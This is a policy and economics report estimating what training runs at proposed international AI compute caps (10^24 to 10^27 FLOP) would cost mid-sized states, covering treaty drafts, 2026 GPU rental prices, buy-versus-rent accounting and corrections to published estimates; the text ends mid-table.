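# What mid-sized states can afford to train under an international compute cap

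## What a training cap is and why state budgets test its cost

A training-compute cap is a proposed rule that would forbid training an artificial intelligence model with more than a set number of computing operations. Since 2023, researchers who fear that AI could become too capable to control have drafted treaties around such a cap, but no government has adopted one. The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and the level determines who could afford to train a model at the cap. Inspectors would have few organisations to watch if only the largest American and Chinese companies could pay for such a training run, but many more if a mid-sized state could pay for one out of its ordinary AI budget.

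### Training and its unit of measurement

A language model is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. A program then measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers call the long first pass over general text pre-training. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, write code or reason through a problem, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training reinforces the attempts that score higher.

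Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten (10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than a total. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that researchers commonly use as a reference, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

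A simple formula gives a good estimate of the pre-training total:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum takes two operations, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A model with 10 billion active parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

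Post-training, which uses compute on top of pre-training, matters more now than it did when European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. At that time, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A cap that counted only pre-training would miss such gains.

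### What a cap would forbid

The proposal with the most detailed rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about uncontrollable AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article. A coalition led by the United States and China would use it to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Three limits apply to training:

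- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance and stay under monitoring.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which here includes any further training of models older than the treaty.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP are not subject to oversight. People may keep using existing models, including those that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty's technical body may also grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

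The definitions are hard to evade. A "training run" covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches that update a model's parameters. Developers must count the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Without that rule, a developer could switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which chips perform faster, and claim that each operation counted for half.

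The monitoring band would constrain a state planning its own model as much as the ban would. Before starting a run in that band, the state would have to disclose its training code, data and FLOP estimate, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site. Either side's inspectors could refuse, so even a government with the money for a run just under 10^24 FLOP would need both countries' consent.

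### MIRI's reasons for its numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable. Nobody can know what a model is able to do until someone has trained it, however, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate FLOP before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. FLOP also track capability roughly and cost more closely, so anyone can estimate what training at the cap would cost and compare that with a state's budget.

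The same researchers concede several weaknesses. Better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from fewer FLOP. The effect of compute spent on post-training, or on running a finished model for longer on each answer, is less well understood than that of pre-training compute. The accounting rules also need more work.

MIRI bases the level of the cap partly on the fact that no one knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers have measured "scaling laws" that link pre-training compute to how well a model predicts text, but prediction scores are hard to translate into real-world abilities, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. The best models may also already be close to abilities that MIRI regards as dangerous, such as helping novices develop biological weapons or doing AI research unaided. MIRI concludes that the cap should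 be well below the compute used to train frontier models.

The delay before the treaty starts is another reason for a lower cap. MIRI imagines it taking effect one or two years after its proposal, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run on the treaty's first day would produce a model as capable as one that needed 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was proposed, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster. These arguments make a fair case for a cap well under the frontier, but a much weaker one for choosing 10^24 over, say, 3 × 10^23. MIRI calls its choice a gamble and says it is not tied to the exact figures.

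The reasons for the other two limits are more concrete. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The developers of many of these models had released the trained parameters for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but a limit on post-training can stop people from improving them much. The 10^22 threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless.

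One reason to set the cap higher is that larger runs are easier to detect. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, but it gave the point little weight. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. To address this, their draft requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100). Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, optimistically assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

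### Other proposed ceilings, and the EU's threshold

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10^24 FLOP figure two years before MIRI's draft appeared. It called this the "moratorium threshold" and set a "danger threshold" at 10^21. Developers training between the two thresholds would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Large training runs now mostly use shorter formats, so negotiators would have to settle how to count operations in those formats.

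Miotti offers less justification than MIRI. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT and says that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Under its proposal, only a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could train above the ceiling, under strict security. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Scientists from all signatory countries would work there, so a smaller member state could take part in frontier research without paying for its own frontier training run.

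*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar scheme by Bilge. A joint laboratory would take over development above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of Miotti's figure, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. The highest ceiling is in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit, with registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP. Unlike the other proposals, Aguirre's also limits how fast a finished model can run, to 10^20 FLOP per second.

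The EU's AI Act also sets a compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but it triggers regulation rather than capping training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that a general-purpose model above that threshold is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must meet extra requirements. The provider may still train the model and sell it. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, used 10^26 FLOP in a similar way to identify "controlled models". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this use of compute as a first filter to select models for notification and testing. Regulators would then use the test results to inform any further measures. A state whose training project crosses a threshold like the EU's must do compliance work but does not break a treaty, as it would by exceeding a cap.

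This report estimates the cost of training at 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. That range covers all these ceilings except the threshold at which Bilge's laboratory would take over. The ceilings proposed by MIRI and Miotti are at the bottom of the range, Aguirre's is at the top, and Bilge's prohibition is slightly above 10^25. No proposal named here would set a ban at exactly 10^26, but the report includes that level because so many leading models are now just below it.

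### Known models on the scale

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. All three models were near the frontier in 2025 and would have exceeded MIRI's cap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used more compute. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on some 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

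Leading companies now publish training compute figures less often, so a disclosure by Anthropic is valuable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), states that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace themselves by pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A limit could therefore be based on loss instead of FLOP.

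Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that have exceeded 10^26, according to the commenter Vladimir Nesov in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, but if the second is near the truth, even Aguirre's ceiling would soon limit training.

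The table below compares the four ceilings with these models. The middle column shows a model that would use up each ceiling if trained on 100 tokens per active parameter. Developers choose other ratios, so the sizes are only a guide.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | A model that would use all of it | Known models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 41 billion active parameters, 4.1 trillion tokens | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are three to five times over |
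| 10^25 | about 130 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | Those three fit; Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times over |
| 10^26 | about 410 billion active parameters, 41 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1 405B and most Claude models of 2026 fit |
| 10^27 | about 1.3 trillion active parameters, 130 trillion tokens | Everything above fits, as does the guess for Fable 5.0 |

The user backslashN read Kaplan's figure as very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract attention might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's figure applies to a company with some of the best algorithms. A state that bought 10^26 FLOP would match the computation behind a 2026 Claude model but lack the company's methods, data and staff, so it would probably get a weaker model.

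### Middle powers and public money

In this report, a middle power is a state or bloc other than the United States and China with the money or institutions to run a national AI programme. India, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan and Switzerland qualify, though their means differ greatly.

Mid-sized states matter to a cap because the United States and China cannot make it hold alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join the treaty, and propose export controls on AI chips for those that don't. Any state that can pay for a training run at the cap can also, in principle,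 pay for one somewhat above it, so inspectors need access to all of them.

The number of capable states is likely to grow. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI also expects more models to exceed any fixed threshold each year. These forecasts assume no cap. They also count models, and one company may train several, so they do not give the number of capable states. But they show how quickly training runs of a given size become common. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of reaching a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

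A middle power would also have more reason to sign if the cap were low enough for it to afford, since it could then train a model as large as anyone else's new one. If it could not afford to reach the cap, the treaty would leave the current leaders ahead while subjecting everyone else to inspections. Even a low cap would not bring full equality, because MIRI's draft lets the owners of larger, older models keep using them.

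Public budgets are a good way to test what a cap would cost states. Governments would sign the agreement, and they can direct their own programmes without having to persuade a company. They also publish what they plan to spend, and often how many chips they have bought, while private developers seldom reveal either. Each country's planned spending can then be compared with the price of a training run at each compute level, which MIRI puts at around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP.

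A public budget leaves out much of the compute that a country could use. Private firms, including less famous ones, own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A country with a modest public programme may host large commercial data centres, whose owners might train a model themselves or sell time to the state. Governments and companies can also rent chips abroad, which a count of the chips inside their borders would miss. MIRI's draft would still cover these runs, because each state promises to stay under the ceiling and to hold everyone in its jurisdiction to it. If the budgeted money is actually available, a public budget is therefore close to a minimum for what a country could train.

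## Working out what a capped run costs

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the price per chip-hour. At late-2026 rental prices, 10^24 FLOP cost about $2 million. Cost rises in proportion to compute, so 10^27 FLOP cost about $2 billion. Published estimates for runs near the bottom of that range vary from half to twice as much. They differ mainly because some researchers assume faster chips, and some count the price of a whole cluster as the cost of a single run.

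### The formula and the standard run

Two lines of arithmetic give the cost:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one AI chip, or graphics processing unit (GPU), used for one hour. Peak speed is the most FLOP per second the chip can perform, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. It never gets close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory or waiting for results from other chips.

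The standard run is the yardstick for every budget examined below. It lasts 90 days, gets 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each H100 (40% of the 16-bit peak) and pays $3 per H100-hour. For a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In one hour, an H100 performs 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP.
2. Dividing 10^24 by 1.44 × 10^18 gives about 694,000 H100-hours.
3. At $3 an hour, these cost about $2.1 million.
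4. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so the run needs 694,000 ÷ 2,160, or about 322 H100s.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | H100s for 90 days | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 694,000 | $2.1 million | 322 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $21 million | 3,215 | 3.8 MW |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $208 million | 32,150 | 38 MW |
| 10^27 | 694 million | $2.1 billion | 321,500 | 380 MW |

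The power column assumes about 1.2 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rate to calculate energy use in its cost estimates of national models for Brazil and Mexico.

In this formula, a longer run needs fewer chips, but the rental bill stays the same. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a hundred would take about nine and a half months. A government short of chips can therefore wait longer instead of paying more, though its model will be more out of date when it is finished.

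### How fast chips work in practice

Meta is one of two developers that have published enough detail to check the assumed speed. Its technical report on Llama 3 (2024) gives a utilisation of 38 to 43% in 16-bit arithmetic for the 405-billion-parameter model, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The average over the whole job was slightly lower, at 3.4 × 10^14, based on the 30.8 million H100-hours Meta reported for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Those hours probably include restarts and slower stages of training. Meta counted 466 interruptions over one 54-day period on 16,384 chips.

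DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives the same speed. DeepSeek trained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It used 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. That works out at 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. A third check, later in this report, uses the chip-hours of A.X K1, a model from South Korea's national programme.

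The standard run is therefore slightly optimistic. At the speed Meta and DeepSeek achieved, 10^24 FLOP would take about 817,000 H100-hours and cost $2.5 million. Both companies employ engineers with long experience of large clusters, and a new national team might do worse. At 20% utilisation the run would cost $4.2 million, double the standard estimate. At 50%, which would be excellent, it would cost $1.7 million.

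The choice of number format matters less than chip specifications suggest. An H100 can perform 8-bit arithmetic at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed, which would halve the cost of a run if training sped up by the same factor. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication for its V3 model in 8-bit but averaged only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Shorter numbers speed up the arithmetic, but chips still have to wait for each other, and some steps need longer numbers to keep training stable. V3 also sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model spread over many chips, which adds to the waiting. A 16-bit version might have been slower, so 8-bit arithmetic probably saved DeepSeek something, but V3's results don't justify budgeting for double the speed.

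A developer who reports 40% utilisation usually means 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak. An estimate that applies that percentage to the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, will give half the true number of GPU-hours.

Because MIRI's draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, faster arithmetic would make a capped run cheaper without allowing a larger one.

### Rental prices rose in 2026

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling because Nvidia was shipping a newer generation, Blackwell, that delivered more computation per dollar. One-year contracts fell from $2.70 to $3.40 per H100-hour in the first half of 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history published alongside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

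Then the trend reversed. The typical one-year price went from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It attributes the rise to both demand and supply:

- Use of coding agents, image and video generators and freely downloadable models grew quickly, and all of them need chips to run on.
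- Contract prices for some kinds of memory rose to four or five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.
- AI laboratories renewed the contracts on their old H100s, so few of those chips came back onto the market.

By March, SemiAnalysis was struggling to find even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half the providers it asked had sold out. A state that wanted 322 chips for a 10^24 run would have been looking for about five times as many as SemiAnalysis was. It could have had the money for a capped run and still been unable to start it.

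H100 rental prices rose again in autumn 2026, making it more expensive for a state to train its own model. On 7 September the trading platform Ornn recorded $3.28 per H100-hour, up from $2.69 a month earlier, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Meanwhile, using somebody else's model became cheaper. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

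### Why the price indices disagree

Published prices for an H100-hour in November 2026 ranged from under $3 to almost $4. The highest of the main figures comes from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the advertised prices of 75 cloud providers. A lower one appears in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a news item that does not name the index behind its numbers. A month earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the prices of completed rentals with advertised prices. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, also reports December readings for Blackwell chips from Ornn and SemiAnalysis.

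| Source and what it measures | Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 정: Ornn index | 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| EconoTimes: completed rentals | 16 October | $2.74 | | |
| EconoTimes: advertised, on demand | mid-October | $3.53 | | |
| Sarı: advertised, on demand | November | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 |
| Sarı: advertised, reserved | 2 November | $3.26 | | |
| EconoTimes: "implied" price | 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |
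| Сизов: Ornn index | early December | | | $8.92 |
| Сизов: SemiAnalysis index | early December | | | $6.62 |

Much of the gap is the difference between asking prices and what buyers pay. The October figure of $2.74 was an average of completed rentals, weighted by rental size, at "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The $3.53 was the midpoint of 36 advertised prices. Large customers negotiate in private, and SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often move only after contract prices do. Cloud companies tend to keep an on-demand price fixed for months, then change it abruptly when their chips are fully rented or sitting idle.

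Prices also depend on contract terms. In Sarı's data, the median price for H100s reserved in advance is $3.26 instead of $3.92, although the two medians come from different sets of providers. Chips of the H100's generation are about 46% cheaper for customers who let the provider interrupt them at any time. A training run can use interruptible chips if it saves its progress often, but a job spread over hundreds of them may lose a lot of time to restarts.

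The indices also weight providers differently. Sarı takes the median across providers, so a small marketplace counts as much as Microsoft, while SemiAnalysis gives the biggest clouds more weight. The choice makes a large difference because prices vary widely. Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 an hour from Beam and $13.78 from Microsoft Azure. These listings cover different server configurations, and some may be for chips that aren't available. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings.

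Financial firms are now trying to standardise the market. In December S&P Global began publishing daily US prices for on-demand and interruptible use of four Nvidia chips (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The futures exchange operator CME Group plans contracts that would each represent a month's rent of an H100 or a B200. If these contracts catch on, a finance ministry could fix the price of a training run before finding the chips.

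The $3 rental price used for the standard run is close to what buyers paid in completed rentals and below advertised prices. It suits a buyer who negotiates a contract of a few months for hundreds or thousands of chips. A 10^24 run would cost $2.7 million at Sarı's on-demand median, and would have cost $1.2 million at SemiAnalysis's low of October 2025. These differences are no larger than those caused by variation in utilisation.

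Rental prices may have begun to fall at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Yet the Ornn and SemiAnalysis figures relayed by Сизов were still well above their levels three months earlier. Ornn had seen only a small, one-off dip after new US restrictions on Chinese customers' remote access to chips. The surplus may be real but not yet visible in the indices.

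At the higher ceilings, $3 is more an accounting price than one a state could get. A 10^26 run needs the equivalent of 32,150 H100s for three months. SemiAnalysis says that AI labs rent clusters of about this size on four- or five-year contracts, and that most large neoclouds prefer to commit chips for at least a year. A state that wanted such a cluster for only 90 days would have to find an owner willing to interrupt other business, or sign a long contract and find another use for the remaining time.

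### Newer chips

A newer chip lowers the cost of a run only if its speed has risen by a larger proportion than its rent. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so at equal utilisation it does the work of 2.25 H100s. It matches the standard run's $3 per H100-hour when it rents for $6.75 an hour, Ornn's price in early September. Ornn's December price of $8.92 is equivalent to $3.96 per H100-hour, about a third above the standard price, while SemiAnalysis's $6.62 is equivalent to $2.94, slightly below it.

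The H200 is worse value for training than the H100. It has the same peak speed but more memory, and at the November prices it cost 18% to 133% more to rent. Customers who run large models for many users at once value the extra memory and have bid up the rent. The memory can also raise utilisation in training, though hardly enough to justify the highest of these premiums. SemiAnalysis finds that training jobs can get the best value from H100s, which has helped keep demand for the older chip high.

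Older chips do not help much either. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a median advertised price of $1.94 per hour. At Sarı's prices, it costs half as much per hour as an H100 but is less than a third as fast, so a 10^24 FLOP run would cost $4.3 million.

### Renting, buying and depreciation

The largest differences between published costs come from accounting, such as whether the chips are bought or rented. Malagon and colleagues assume a purchase price of $33,000 per H100 plus 30% for the rest of the server and the network, or $42,900 in all. At that price, a government that bought the 322 chips for a 10^24 run would pay $13.8 million, more than six times the rental bill. The cluster for a 10^26 run would cost $1.4 billion.

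The government still has the chips after the run. If renting costs $3 per chip-hour, buying becomes cheaper after about 20 months of constant use, leaving aside electricity and staff. If the government spreads the purchase over five years and counts only the hours the run uses, each chip-hour costs $0.98. Electricity at $110 per megawatt-hour, the Brazilian rate in the study, adds about $0.13. On this basis, the same 10^24 run costs less than $800,000.

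A minister could truthfully give the cost of one 10^24 run as $0.8 million, $2.1 million or $13.8 million. The lowest figure depends on keeping the chips busy for five years. If they stand idle half the time, the charge for each hour of use doubles. The figure also depends on how long the chips stay useful. Spreading the purchase over three years gives $1.63 an hour, and over six years $0.82. Financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for assuming six years, but rising H100 rents in 2026 have made that assumption look more reasonable.

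Long rental contracts fall between buying and short-term renting. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers pay per megawatt of AI data centre:

| Commitment | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |
| Cost of building, spread over five years | $8.6 million to $11.4 million |

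SemiAnalysis estimates about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips per megawatt. Each chip has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so the five-year contracts cost roughly $0.90 to $1.80 per H100-equivalent hour, and the short ones cost about $3.80. A state can therefore at least halve its hourly price by committing for five years, but it must then pay for about 20 times as many hours as a 90-day run uses. For a cluster of 322 H100-equivalents, the five-year total would be $13 million to $25 million. This commitment makes sense if the state wants a permanent research cluster, but it would be very wasteful if the state wants only a single model.

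### Checking two published estimates

MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost a million dollars, which is consistent with its figure of two years on 16 H100s. Sixteen chips running for 730 days add up to about 280,000 H100-hours, which cost $840,000 at $3 an hour. To finish in that time, each chip would have to perform 10^15 useful FLOP per second, two and a half times the speed of the standard run and nearly three times what DeepSeek achieved.

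At the standard speed, the same 16 chips would need almost five years. To reach 10^24 FLOP for a million dollars, a developer would then have to pay $1.44 an hour per chip, just below the low end of SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year rentals in October 2025, when the market was at its lowest.

MIRI's assumption of high efficiency makes sense for inspectors looking for secret clusters. If they underestimated an evader's efficiency, they would permit clusters that are too large. A finance ministry instead risks budgeting too little, so it should assume ordinary efficiency and budget $2 million to $2.5 million rather than $1 million.

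The estimate by Malagon and colleagues needs more correction. They asked whether Brazil or Mexico could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They considered H100 and A100 clusters, with runs of 90 or 150 days, and tested each combination against three limits: 50,000 chips under the US export rules of the time, 10 megawatts of power, and a budget of $52 million based on the first year of a Mexican public internet programme. Every combination met all three. H100 clusters cost $8 million to $14 million and A100 clusters $19 million to $33 million. These figures cover buying the hardware, plus a small amount for electricity.

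Their assumed speed is too high. They multiply the H100's 8-bit peak by a utilisation of 55.2%, which gives 1.1 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second. The 55.2% comes from a 2022 survey of training runs, made before anyone was training large models in 8-bit on H100s. At that speed, their model would take 755,000 H100-hours to train. Pre-training their benchmark model took DeepSeek 2.66 million GPU-hours, three and a half times as many.

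The chip count in the text is also wrong. Malagon and colleagues give about 350 H100s for the 150-day run, but by their formula, the 90-day run needs 350 and the 150-day run only 210. The peak load they give for the 150-day run, 0.41 megawatts, belongs to the 90-day cluster too. They write that longer schedules reduce energy use, but their formula gives the same total for both runs, since the longer run uses fewer chips for more days.

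Brazil's 16% import duty does not show up in the results. By the formula, 350 H100s would cost about $15 million in Mexico, which has no duty, and $17.4 million in Brazil. The published table lists Brazil as slightly cheaper, at $13.78 million compared with $13.82 million for Mexico, even though, according to the text, the duty adds several million dollars at scale. Both published figures are also lower than the formula gives without a duty.

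Repeating the calculation with the standard run's 40% of 16-bit peak, and with the duty included, gives very different prices:

| Cluster for 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Chips | Mexico | Brazil | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 965 | $41 million | $48 million | $14 million |
| H100, 150 days | 579 | $25 million | $29 million | $8 million |
| A100, 90 days | 3,090 | $48 million | $56 million | $33 million |
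| A100, 150 days | 1,855 | $29 million | $34 million | $20 million |

The main conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. Either country could still buy enough H100s for under $52 million, and only the 90-day A100 cluster in Brazil would cost more. The faster H100 cluster would draw about 1.1 megawatts, slightly above the level at which, by the study's estimate, a city site would need extra permits and equipment.

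Malagon and colleagues also wrongly conclude that hardware efficiency is the decisive variable. They base this on their estimate that A100 clusters cost more than twice as much as H100 clusters, but they used the H100's 8-bit speed and the A100's 16-bit speed, which made the H100 look six times as fast. With both in 16-bit, the H100 is about three times as fast and, at their prices, nearly three times as expensive, so the A100 clusters cost only about 17% more to buy. Second-hand A100s would therefore be a tolerable substitute for countries that cannot get newer chips.

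Renting would be far cheaper than any of these purchases. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost $6.3 million. The study's range of $8 million to $14 million is therefore too low for buying the cluster and too high for renting the chips for one run.

### What the final run leaves out

All the figures so far are for one successful training run. Developers first train many smaller models to choose the design, data mix and settings, and some large runs fail and have to start again. Developers also need staff to build and run all of this, and they have to collect, clean and sometimes pay for the text. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded its earlier research and experiments, a qualification that many news reports left out.

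*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the best historical breakdown. It covers GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and charges each project only for the part of the hardware's life that it used. Research staff, including the value of their shares in the company, made up 29 to 49% of the development cost. Energy made up 2 to 6%, and chips, servers and networks accounted for the rest. The paper estimates that developing a model, including experiments and the final run, took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, with a middle value of 2.2.

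These figures give the cost of a whole programme as a multiple of its final run. With the fewest experiments and the lowest staff share, the multiple is 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.29), or 1.7. With the most experiments and the highest staff share, it is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 7.8. The middle values give about 3.6. In round numbers, a programme costs between two and eight times as much as its final run, and four times is a reasonable first guess.

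| Ceiling (FLOP) | Final run | Programme at 2× | Programme at 4× | Programme at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2.1 million | $4 million | $8 million | $17 million |
| 10^25 | $21 million | $42 million | $83 million | $167 million |
| 10^26 | $208 million | $417 million | $833 million | $1.7 billion |
| 10^27 | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion | $8.3 billion | $17 billion |

More recent evidence suggests that leading companies now spend a larger share on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final runs of the models it released. But OpenAI was inventing new methods and developing several products at once. A state could skip much of that work by copying a published design, as many developers have done with DeepSeek's. Its multiplier on compute could then be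 near the low end, though its model would also be some way behind the leading ones.

Staff costs make the multiplier depend on the size of the run. A small national team of 30 people, each costing $200,000 a year, would cost $6 million a year, almost three times the chip time for a 10^24 run. At that ceiling, even the fourfold multiplier may be too low unless universities or companies already pay the researchers. The same team would add less than a third to the cost of a 10^25 run and about 3% at 10^26, although a larger run would need more people, including engineers private laboratories also want to hire.

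Data is the hardest item to price. Cottier and colleagues have no separate category for it, and its cost depends heavily on the language. An English model can start from large free collections of web text. A government that wants a model that works well in a language with little text online may have to scan archives, license books and newspapers, and pay people to write examples. Those costs do not fall if the cap is lower, so they would take up a larger share of the budget for a small run.

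## From an announced budget to chips one team can use

The largest model a state can train depends on how many chips one team can use at once, and for how long. An announced AI budget of $100 million would cover the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run almost five times over, but parliament may not have approved the money yet, the chips may go to several sites, and hundreds of researchers may share them. To find out what one team can use, an analyst has to follow the programme from its announcement to its allocation rules.

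| Question | Where to look | The mistake if skipped |
|---|---|---|
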